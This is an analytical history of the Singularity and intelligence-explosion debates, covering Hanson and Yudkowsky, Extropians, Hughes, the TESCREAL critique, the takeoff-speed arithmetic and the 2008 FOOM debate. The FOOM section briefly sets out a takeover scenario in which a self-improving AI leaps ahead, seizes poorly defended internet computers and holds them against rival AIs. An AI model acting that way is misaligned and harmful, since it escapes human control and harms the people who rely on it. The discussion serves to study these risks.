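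Hanson asked where such estimates came from, if not from the history of human improvement. In that history, whole economies improve together, and large, easy gains are very rare. Yudkowsky answered that AI had advanced through a few big wins in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson replied that Yudkowsky should then be able to write all those wins on one short page, and that anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else.

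Yudkowsky replied by writing down five of them, in a sentence each, and added that the central insight of general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. They also disagreed about Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko was on Yudkowsky's list. Lenat had concluded that people had already found most of the big wins, and had gone on to build Cyc, an enormous store of common-sense facts. Yudkowsky said that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed.

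He was right about Cyc, and neural networks, another idea on his page, became the basis of nearly all of today's AI. But neural networks were already decades old in 1998, and making them work this well took huge amounts of data and computing power, as well as many small improvements by thousands of people. That history is closer to Hanson's account of progress.

Hanson also attacked the argument for a speed explosion, in which computers design ever faster computers. If the amount of thinking determined the pace of progress, he said, doubling times should already have fallen as more people worked on chips. Yudkowsky agreed that the argument, which he had meant as an illustration of positive feedback, did not describe a plausible situation. He said he believed in the Singularity because he thought he could bring it about himself. He expected to have a transhuman intelligence running within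 five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing a week after the debate officially ended. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted on 27 September, Hanson imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. The AI works faster as it improves, but it tries the easiest and most promising ideas first. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each improvement takes 20 per cent more work than the one before. After twenty improvements the AI is nearly seven times as capable, but the next one takes almost six times as long as the first. If each takes only 5 per cent more work, the improvements come faster and faster, and even an endless series of them would take only 22 times as long as the first. The outcome depends on whether the work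 gets harder faster than the AI gets better, and neither man had evidence about which would happen with an AI that redesigns itself. They resumed the dispute at much greater length ten years later.

### Whether people could understand greater minds

Vinge had compared people's understanding of superhuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish can't grasp anything abstract, while people have a general language in which they can express almost any idea. He expected the future to be gradually harder to predict the further ahead people looked, as it always had been. He asked Vinge to stop calling it unknowable because he thought the word had become an excuse not to think about it.

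Hal Finney accepted that people might be like insects to these minds, but he concluded that we might still predict some simple things about posthumans. An insect probably understands nothing, but its instincts contain a rough model of the world that covers people well enough for its purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and fleas thrive on people without any idea of what people think about. Finney's point is sound but offers limited comfort, because these instincts don't let a butterfly foresee that someone will pave over its meadow.

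Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had treated as one: that change would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what followed. He didn't share the others' doubts about speed, but he objected to the third claim because anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. He thought the future would largely reflect the values of whoever built the superintelligence. He found it hard to see why anyone would build one that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches, though he allowed that a serious mistake could give it values its makers never intended. The institute later argued that such a mistake was likely unless the makers took great care.

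Vinge conceded the most on this question. His intuition was still that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it and found the milder view more and more plausible. He suggested that a superhuman creature might have a conscious self no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He now claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

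### Whether one group could pull ahead

Anders Sandberg asked whether faster change would let a small group get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. People who have one new technology are better placed to get the next, but technology also spreads through trade, publication and imitation. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because almost nobody but the rich had one, but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population did. A group that pulls ahead also needs specialists in more and more fields. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

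By that estimate, an institute with a basement nanotechnology laboratory, as in Yudkowsky's timetable for 2008, is far too small. But the estimate is for human specialists, and an AI that could copy itself might supply its own. Sandberg also observed that the United States had been unable to control the development of nuclear weapons worldwide. To dominate everyone else, the owners of a technology would have to detect every rival, be far enough ahead to stop them all, and be willing to do it.

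The science-fiction writer David Brin saw three ways forward: some form of singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into a traditional society that discourages dangerous exploration. He hoped for the first because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that people needed to become wiser quickly. But he distrusted his own hope, because bright people had put the same kind of faith in Marx, Freud, nuclear power and space colonies, often with some contempt for the society around them. He thought a good outcome depended on institutions that hold people to account, such as science and democracy.

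Vinge agreed that self-destruction was quite plausible. He was especially afraid of two states racing to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. He hoped for a soft takeoff, a slow passage from human-level machines to superintelligence, because it would be "ever so much safer". But in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, he ranked a very hard, or fast, takeoff first among the possibilities. He ranked second a future in which the Singularity never happens because people never learn to manage very complex software.

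Vinge suggested watching how engineers build software. If they kept specifying exactly what their systems do, software would probably stall. If they turned to unpredictable methods more like those of biology, the Singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, became the dominant approach to AI soon after 2012, so he was nearly right about the method and the date.

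Hanson was less impressed. He had chosen Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". He now concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would follow superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how fast those changes would come. Hanson wrote, "O.K. Uncle". Yudkowsky thought Hanson had been asking the wrong question, because the Singularity was a real event that would happen to Earth and not a concept in Vinge's mind. That is true, but without a fixed claim to test, defenders of the Singularity could always switch to a different claim. Yudkowsky also wrote a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which each man sees the Singularity "as if he himself had invented it".

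### The Extropian ideal

The Extropians also had different goals from the singularitarians. Version 3.0 of their principles, from the same year as the debate, lists more than a dozen technologies they looked forward to, including AI, but does not mention a Singularity. Max More wanted people to become posthuman by working on themselves, using methods already available, such as meditation and training in critical thinking, and future ones, such as joining brains to computers. Each person would decide what to change and would bear the risk.

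Max More believed that faith in rescue by an outside force, whether God, the state or extraterrestrials, makes people passive. He also denied that any group of experts could understand a society well enough to redesign it. He wanted many people to try many things at once, and called the resulting society an "extropia" to distinguish it from a utopia, which is perfect and therefore never changes.

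This is a strong objection to *The Plan to Singularity*, under which a few engineers would have made the most important decision in history. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Someone who takes a bad smart drug mainly harms himself, whereas an unsafe superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to the experiment. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he didn't specify in his principles who would enforce the caution.

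In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More accepted only part of the idea. He rejected an instantaneous Singularity and one in which a self-improving AI leaves humans behind. He expected a "surge", a historically brief passage to a posthuman condition, with different people at different stages of it. He thought people would probably achieve very long lives before superintelligence. His best guess for the date was around the middle of the century, not far from Kurzweil's.

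He worried more about how the idea affected people. He already knew advocates of longer life who neither exercised nor ate well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time, and he feared that "Passive Singularitarians" would take the same attitude to the whole future. Kurzweil shared his dislike of passivity but thought the longing for salvation might itself be an anticipation of the Singularity. More later moved further from the idea of a single event. In 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he said that a surge might trail off and that there might be "a series of surges".

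In the mid-2000s More turned his view of risk into a rule for public policy, the proactionary principle. He meant it as a reply to the precautionary principle, which in its strict form requires people to show that a technology is safe before they use it. More put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. He wanted them to count the benefits a restriction would destroy and to deal with known dangers before hypothetical ones. This makes sense for a new medicine, since people also die waiting for it, but it works badly for superintelligence, because the danger stays hypothetical until someone builds the machine, and by then it may be too late to act on the evidence.

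More has applied the same reasoning to AI. In 2023 he published an essay that weighed existential risk against "existential opportunity". Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI: beware binary thinking*, objected that it seemed to leave humanity only a choice between stopping advanced AI out of fear and hurrying towards its benefits. More put the question less starkly in 2025, in *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*. In a passage from the second, quoted by a reader, he asks whether people could keep accelerating change but avoid an intelligence explosion. Another reader of More's essay doubted that change was accelerating, because American productivity grew by 110 per cent from 1950 to 1985 but by only 79 per cent over the next 35 years.

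In January 2026, More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to argue about AI again. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report by a writer firmly on the transhumanist side, More stressed the risk of not using advanced AI, because everyone now alive is dying of ageing and AI could help. Yudkowsky, who had made the same argument for haste in 1999, now told the others that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies.

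More's argument also fits poorly with his forecast. If progress comes in surges that may fade, AI might cure ageing too late for many of the people he hopes to save. An AI powerful enough to end ageing soon would be much closer to the sudden superintelligence he doubts.

### Hughes and democratic transhumanism

James Hughes, an American sociologist, agreed with More that people should be free to enhance themselves, but he did not trust the market to make enhancements available to everyone. He helped lead the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded in 1998 for transhumanists of all political views. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes argued for what he called democratic transhumanism. He wrote that governments should make sure enhancements are safe and help pay for them so that the poor can have them too. Within those limits, he thought adults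 should control their own bodies and minds.

Sandberg's example of mobile phones suggests that the market might do much of this without help. He thought critics who feared a genetic upper class had forgotten how quickly new technology spreads. But mass production made phones cheap, while many medical treatments remain expensive for decades unless an insurer or a government pays. Hughes's case is strongest for enhancements that would remain expensive in the same way.

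In a 2008 essay on millennial thinking, Hughes treated singularitarianism as a modern relative of religious movements that expect the world to be transformed. He thought such movements tempt some members into fatalism, where politics seems pointless because the outcome is inevitable, and others into believing that a small elect will save everyone. The charge of fatalism doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who demanded action from his followers, though it does fit the passive believers who worried More. The belief in a saving elect fits the Plan very well, with its small group of engineers.

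Hughes's remedy, however, needs time. A legislature can regulate a treatment while it spreads over twenty years, but it would have to act before a takeoff that lasts an afternoon.

| | Singularitarian (Yudkowsky, 2000) | Extropian (More) | Democratic transhumanist (Hughes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives change | An AI that improves itself | Many technologies, and individuals who use them on themselves | Technology and politics together |
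| How fast it comes | Hours to weeks, once the AI can redesign itself | In surges, over years or decades | Slowly enough for laws to keep up |
| Who decides | The engineers who understand the AI best | Each person | Voters and governments, with each adult in charge of their own body |
| What to do now | Pay for a seed AI and build it | Improve yourself, support research and resist needless restrictions | Regulate for safety and pay for fair access |

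## Critics who see a religion or an ideology of power

James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, compared singularitarians to believers in the end of the world. Scholars outside the movement have made the comparison in more detail. Since 2023, other critics have added the political charge that these ideas descend from eugenics and help the people who build AI gain power and escape blame.

### The comparison with religion

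In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compared early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world with popular books on robotics and AI. He found that believers in both feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. In the books, the alienation comes from the human body and its limits. Heaven is a virtual world that people share with intelligent machines. They enter it by copying their minds into computers, where they will think better and never die, because someone can always make another copy.

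According to a brief from CTNS, a centre for theology and the natural sciences in California, the theologian William Grassie called the Singularity movement "a kind of secular religion" with a messianic vision of the end times. In a February 2026 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot wrote that the movement sees a period of upheaval as a necessary step towards a new Eden.

Critics can find plenty of material for this comparison in the founding texts of singularitarianism. In the Principles, Yudkowsky called Apotheosis "the Grand Prize, the true Utopia". He wrote that he could look any starving beggar or abused child in the eye because he was working to end all such suffering for good. He also thought that people who imagine a mind far greater than their own begin to reshape themselves in its image.

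The resemblance to religion is closest on the defeat of death, which Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both hoped to see in their own lifetimes. It is weaker on the Singularity itself. Kurzweil bases his law and his date on the price of computing, which anyone can check, whereas a prophet relies on God's promise that the end will come. Yudkowsky wrote of the better world, "It's not a promise. It can never be a promise." He wanted activists because he thought the outcome could go either way.

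An elect can mean the people who are saved or the people who do the saving. *The Plan to Singularity* described a small group of saviours, the engineers who would act on everyone else's behalf. But Yudkowsky rejected the idea that only some people would be saved. He was confident that nobody's fate would depend on their convictions or native talents, because the forces involved would be far too large for such differences to matter.

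He also anticipated the comparison with religion. He banned mysticism from the engineering and denied that his principles were articles of faith. He wrote that he would use a magical ritual for creating an AI "in a flash" if he were convinced he had found one, but that history gave him no reason to expect magic to work. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks singularitarians believe in the supernatural. Geraci, however, argued that old religious hopes had acquired the authority of science, and people can have such hopes without using mystical language.

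Apolline Taillandier, who studies the history of political ideas, looked for the roots of these hopes in liberalism. For *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), she read mainly American writing since the 1960s on nanotechnology, superintelligence and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. She found three pictures of the posthuman future, which she called Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. All three appear to share a religious-looking interest in a "cosmic" destiny for humanity, but each has its own liberal idea of who or what drives history. Her account fits the disputes of the 1990s better than a single story about the end times does. More and Yudkowsky both wanted to abolish death, but they disagreed about whether many individuals or one team of engineers should bring this about.

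These criticisms don't bear on whether a superintelligence is coming. A physicist who warned in 1939 that a single bomb might soon destroy a city was right, even though his warning also resembled a religious prophecy of destruction that only a few initiates could foresee.

The comparison is more useful as a warning about bias. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued that when people can't get something they badly want, such as an escape from death, they accept a promise of it instead. If so, many people would find the Singularity attractive whether or not it was likely, so their belief is weak evidence for it. The arguments still have to be judged separately. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity, so it is fair to suspect that wishful thinking influenced his choice. But he had the same reason to hope for human-level AI by 2029, and that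 forecast has held up very well.

The comparison to religion is also too broad. The institute came to believe that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless its designers took great care. Critics call that view apocalyptic too, although it offers no salvation by default. If predictions of paradise and extinction both count as end-times belief, the resemblance doesn't help anyone decide which to expect.

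### The seven letters of TESCREAL

The philosopher Émile Torres combined the religious comparison with a political one. Torres used to be a longtermist, someone who thinks the long-term future is among the most important considerations in ethics, and now considers that view deeply harmful. In 2023, Torres coined the acronym "TESCREAL" with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. The acronym covers seven movements that the two treat as one bundle.

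| Letters | Movement | Central idea | Connection with the early institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People may and should use technology to overcome human limits | Yudkowsky named it as part of his movement's heritage |
| E | Extropianism | A libertarian-leaning transhumanism of perpetual progress | He recruited on its mailing list |
| S | Singularitarianism | Technology will soon create minds smarter than human ones | He turned it into a programme of action |
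| C | Cosmism, in its modern form | Humans and their machines should spread through the universe and transform it | Ben Goertzel, who worked at the institute, wrote a manifesto for it |
| R | Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and form truer beliefs | Yudkowsky founded the community |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can | Many of its members worry about advanced AI |
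| L | Longtermism | The effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously | Nick Bostrom, one of its leading thinkers, took part in the Extropian debates |

The last column shows that the overlap is real. Yudkowsky alone had a part in at least four of the seven.

DAIR, Gebru's research institute, introduces the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* by asking how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres argued in a 2024 paper that much of the motive comes from values rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism therefore remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They also argued that the movement's systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.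 Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a machine that is supposed to know everything.

### The descent from eugenics

Eugenicists in the early twentieth century tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, sometimes by force. Gebru and Torres see the later hope of improving people through technology as a second wave of eugenics, and they include transhumanism in it.

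Documents support this line of descent best for the first letter, which stands for transhumanism. Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia's summary of the paper. So he was still involved in eugenics after he wrote the essay.

It is harder to show that Max More took anything from Huxley besides the word "transhumanism". More wanted each person to decide what to change about themselves, which is nearly the opposite of a state deciding who may breed. Gebru and Torres can reply that improvement by individual choice is what they mean by the second wave of eugenics. But then transhumanism counts as eugenics by definition, whatever More took from Huxley, and the dispute is about how widely to use the word "eugenics".

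The evidence is weaker for singularitarianism. I. J. Good reasoned about machines that design machines, and Vinge relied mainly on trends in computer hardware. Neither argument requires a premise about human heredity. In the Principles, Yudkowsky traced his movement back through "transhumanist anarchocapitalism" and libertarian science fiction to the work of scientists and engineers. Founders can be wrong about their influences, but the texts examined so far are consistent with his account.

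Silva and Oduro (2026) make a more specific charge in *Whose Safety?*, that the bundle relies on the early eugenicists' conceptions of IQ. Some passages in the Principles support them. Yudkowsky called intelligence "the essence of morality" and asked whether a dog could have understood an ape, or a hunter-gatherer could have predicted Socrates. That places hunter-gatherers in an ugly ranking, not far above the apes. But the ranking continues from Socrates to people of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, who had no better brains than he did, so its upper levels reflect accumulated knowledge rather than heredity. Yudkowsky also wanted every human being to rise through it. He excluded people who sought a Singularity for themselves alone, partly because outsiders would be "correctly" calling Singularitarians Nazis if such people took over the name.

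Even a complete line of descent from eugenics would not establish Gebru and Torres's inference that the eugenicists' prejudices are widespread among AI developers. That would require studying the developers. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", and his follower Karl Pearson also developed the statistics of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in AI systems.

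Torres (2025) extended the argument in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. The old eugenicists wanted some groups to dominate others, whereas "digital eugenicists" want to do away with biological humans altogether, either by uploading their minds to computers or by building AIs to take humanity's place. Torres doubts that uploading would save anyone. A computer could run two copies of the same mind, one in France and one in China. If both were you and one died, you would be alive and dead at the same time, so Torres concludes that a self can't be copied.

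As evidence that such views are common, Torres quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. Torres also describes a June 2025 symposium in a San Francisco mansion titled "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After ...". These examples show that the view exists but not how many people hold it. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, but eventually said yes. Torres does not count him as a digital eugenicist because he would rather keep his body than become a program.

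The Principles would have been better evidence for the critics. Yudkowsky wrote that if superintelligences broke people up for their atoms, perhaps they would be right to, and that people enhanced enough to understand the issues "would agree and commit suicide". "Eugenics" is an odd word for this, since everyone would die and he wasn't ranking human groups. But Torres's underlying complaint, that some people would accept the end of humanity for the sake of something better, is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky in 2000. It is no longer fair, because he gave up that view within a few years and MIRI now campaigns to prevent human extinction.

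### Whom the talk of extinction serves

The critics' argument about power does not depend on the history. If AI might bring either paradise or extinction, then the people who build it are doing the most important work in the world, and careful builders have a reason to build it before careless ones do. Harms that AI already causes look minor by comparison. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), an account of the split between AI ethics and alignment research, reports the critics' explanation for this attitude, which is that members of the elite are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first.

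Silva and Oduro tried to measure what the field leaves out. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of these papers and overtook research on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers.

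Part of this contrast comes from the method. Each paper could belong to only one class, and the definition of AI ethics included discrimination while the definition of AI safety did not. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore count as ethics, however dangerous its authors thought the bias was. Silva and Oduro would answer that the field draws the line there. They report that most of the safety frameworks published by leading AI companies have no threshold for racial harm, though Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination to some extent. Their results are good evidence about what safety researchers study, but don't show that the field descends from eugenics, a claim Silva and Oduro take from Gebru and Torres.

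A count of papers also cannot show why people talk about extinction. An executive who sincerely fears it and one who only wants to seem important may make the same speech. Private correspondence might help distinguish them, as might evidence that they lobby against the rules they ask for in public. In the institute's case, the timing counts against a selfish motive. Yudkowsky became convinced of the danger between 2000 and 2003, when there was no superintelligence industry to protect, and this conviction made him postpone the project he most wanted to start.

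Torres also argues that longtermists would sacrifice living people for trillions who have not been born. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), replied that the real disagreement is about facts. People who worry about AI generally expect it soon, so they are also worried about people alive today. A 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting future generations. The actual risk depends on the technology, so neither side can settle it by examining the other's motives.

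A critic can make a stronger case about power by leaving eugenics out. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* studies "up wing" thought, which treats technology, and above all greater intelligence, as a way out of political and ethical disputes. It finds such thinking highly influential in the big technology companies and the US government. *The Plan to Singularity* is a very clear example. In it, Yudkowsky tried to keep the AI's design beyond the reach of voters and governments, and he published his motives for doing so.

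### One label for opposing camps

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, have replied to Gebru and Torres from the left, calling the TESCREAL argument a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They returned to the subject in *Are we living in fast times* (2025), a Bungacast podcast episode that also covered what might replace "bourgeois futurism". Hughes, a democratic transhumanist, is himself a good counterexample to this grouping of philosophies. But "conspiracy theory" is unfair, because Gebru and Torres describe shared ideas and overlapping circles, which need no secret plan. Globaia's summary also notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

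Other critics object to the grouping itself. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* says Democratic Party politics are no doubt influential in AI too, and asks whether they also belong in the bundle. In 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar called the label "highly polemical" and said it ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres had already traced two opposing camps in the bundle, AI's boosters and its "doomers", to common origins. Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that humanity's descendants should spread across the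 stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

But calling someone a "TESCREAList" doesn't show whether they want superintelligence built. The label covers Yudkowsky both in 2000, when he wanted it built as soon as possible, and now. It also separates people with similar views on AI research. As Brennan notes, Torres supports a moratorium on that research, perhaps a permanent one, and is much closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Andreessen is.

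## How fast would the takeoff be?

People who agree that AI will one day improve itself can still disagree about how long the takeoff to superintelligence would last. A takeoff lasting decades would give the builders time to correct mistakes and competitors time to catch up, while in one lasting hours the builders would have to get everything right beforehand. Its length depends mainly on how long a single round of improvement takes and whether each round makes the next one quicker or slower.

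### The sum behind the 1996 essay

Yudkowsky first pictured the takeoff as very fast. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message of 18 November, he announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Its opening, which the blogger Papworth (2005) copied out in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, describes a speed explosion in which computers design ever faster computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the whole series takes four years.

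Yudkowsky put the date at 2021 and added that he would like to do it sooner. He later marked the essay obsolete, and according to Chalmers he no longer endorses the date or the argument from hardware trends. But the sum is still useful, because it shows how much depends on one number. If the first doubling takes *T* years and each one takes *q* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

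*T*(1 − *q*ⁿ) / (1 − *q*) years.

Infinitely many doublings take a total of *T*/(1 − *q*) years if *q* is below 1, but the total time is infinite if *q* is 1 or more. In the essay, *T* is 2 and *q* is one half. The table keeps the first doubling at two years and changes only *q*.

| Each doubling takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | Endless doublings |
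|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times as long as the last | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 times as long | 13 years | 18 years | 20 years |
| Equally long | 20 years | 40 years | No end |
| 1.1 times as long | 32 years | 115 years | No end |

Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before. Progress keeps accelerating, and speed still reaches infinity on a definite date in the model, but a thousandfold gain takes thirteen years. So someone can accept that AI will speed up its own development and still expect a soft takeoff. If the ratio is 1.1, a millionfold gain takes more than a century. Yudkowsky's ratio of one half holds only if the speed of the designers' thinking is the only limit on progress. Chips also need factories and tests, and they get harder to design, as Hanson had pointed out in 1998.

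### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in November 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson thought they disagreed most about whether a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

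Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually useful for improving each other. The firm plans to spend millions improving them in private while selling almost nothing, then suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

Hanson also cited the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It had a long lead in the most powerful technology of the century, but it came nowhere near taking over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software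 would have helped the team much, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's process was not recursive enough, because a better mouse helps an engineer without improving the engineer's brain. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined restricting Intel's engineers to computers from 1998, or giving them sealed ones from 2018, and he expected neither change to make much difference to the pace of chip design. The effect would be much larger if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, because each new chip would speed up the people designing the next one. This is a good answer to the Engelbart example, but it also means that the history of human tool-making is weak evidence about an AI that does its own research, whichever side cites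 it.

Yudkowsky also drew evidence from human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees but have much the same design. Natural selection, which has no foresight, produced the difference in a few million years, and humans then spread over the planet while chimpanzees stayed in the forest. He concluded that modest improvements in a mind's design can make it enormously more powerful. He also thought researchers had probably overlooked insights that would make whole classes of problems easier to solve. An AI that found several of these in a row could leap ahead. It might also seize poorly defended computers on the internet and defend them against later AIs.

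The comparison with chimpanzees shows that better brains were a great advantage at one point in history. But people with modern brains lived as hunters for most of their existence. They gained their advantage over chimpanzees largely through language, which let them pool what each had learned. So the example fits Hanson's emphasis on shared innovation about as well as it fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on better brains.

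Hanson preferred to start from the history of growth. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement that substantially changed the growth rate of the whole world economy. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The change to farming made growth roughly 280 times faster, and the change to industry made it another 60 times faster. If machine intelligence brings another jump of similar size, the economy will double every three weeks to three months.

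An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, so Hanson's takeoff would also be fast. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about who would grow. Hanson expected many firms and countries to trade, copy one another and speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected one project to grow far faster than everyone else. Two jumps are very little to base a forecast on, though, and the pattern doesn't show what causes a jump or when the next one is due.

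Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement when Hanson listed the conditions that let one competitor get far ahead of the rest. A lead grows when early wins make later ones easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when rivals can copy or when firms need each other's products. Hanson said our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, while farming and industry had much less lopsided results, mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with the list. He added recursion, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of its own means of production, and said that competitors who think they are racing for the Holy Grail will share less.

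Public AI models have so far behaved like products in an industry where ideas leak between companies. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index at the end of March 2025 with about 145 points, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later. Google regained the lead on 18 November with Gemini 3 Pro, at 153 points, and lost it again after 23 days. This supports Hanson, but the companies have stronger models they haven't released, and the index would not show a lead among those.

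### Content, architecture and training

Hanson also argued that an AI needs a great deal of content (knowledge and skills) and that clever architecture matters less. He defended Cyc, Lenat's store of common-sense facts, because it at least emphasized content. He thought content took a long time to gather and that no small team could gather enough alone. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to acquire the content it needed on its own.

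Neither man expected AI to develop as it did. Hanson thought that copies of scanned human brains would probably come first, and Yudkowsky had long pictured a hand-written seed AI. Modern AI came from large-scale training, in which a fairly short program running on many thousands of chips adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the network predicts text well. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving problems. The model's abilities lie in those numbers, which nobody wrote, and the model cannot simply read through them and improve them. To improve itself substantially, it has to help design a better training process and gather better data, and then a new training run has to finish.

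Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much content matters. They took one publicly known recipe for building a language model and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The models were small and the tests fairly easy, so the ratio may differ for the largest systems. Some of the gain from data came from cleverer filtering, which counts as insight as much as content. Even so, the result favours Hanson's view of what an AI needs.

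It gives less support to his view that content spreads power. A company that has trained one model can run a million copies of it the next day, all with the same knowledge, whereas hunters and factory workers had to teach each newcomer separately.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The debate ended without a model that both men accepted. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to frame the question so that it could be answered with evidence. A mind can use its work to make its brain bigger, faster or better designed, any of which lets it do more work. He called the gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. As in his 2007 essay, he borrowed the multiplication factor from nuclear physics, which he here called *k*. Growth continues only if *k* is above one.

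The speed of a chain reaction also depends on delay. When the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, the neutron multiplication factor *k* reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost instantly, had given the same *k* on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. For an AI, a change to its own software is like a prompt neutron, and a gain that requires a new chip factory is like a delayed one.

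Yudkowsky described three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below one because each further gain takes exponentially more work. Suppose improvement equals the base-10 logarithm of the work invested. A million (10⁶) units of work then yield 6 units of improvement. If the AI adds those 6 units to its work and tries again, it gets log₁₀(1,000,006), or about 6.000003. Reinvestment adds almost nothing, so life goes on much as before.

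In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above one, as it has been for the world economy. Each AI contributes only a tiny part of all progress, so growth speeds up gradually as AIs take over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who in 1998 had forecast that the economy would come to double every one to twelve months.

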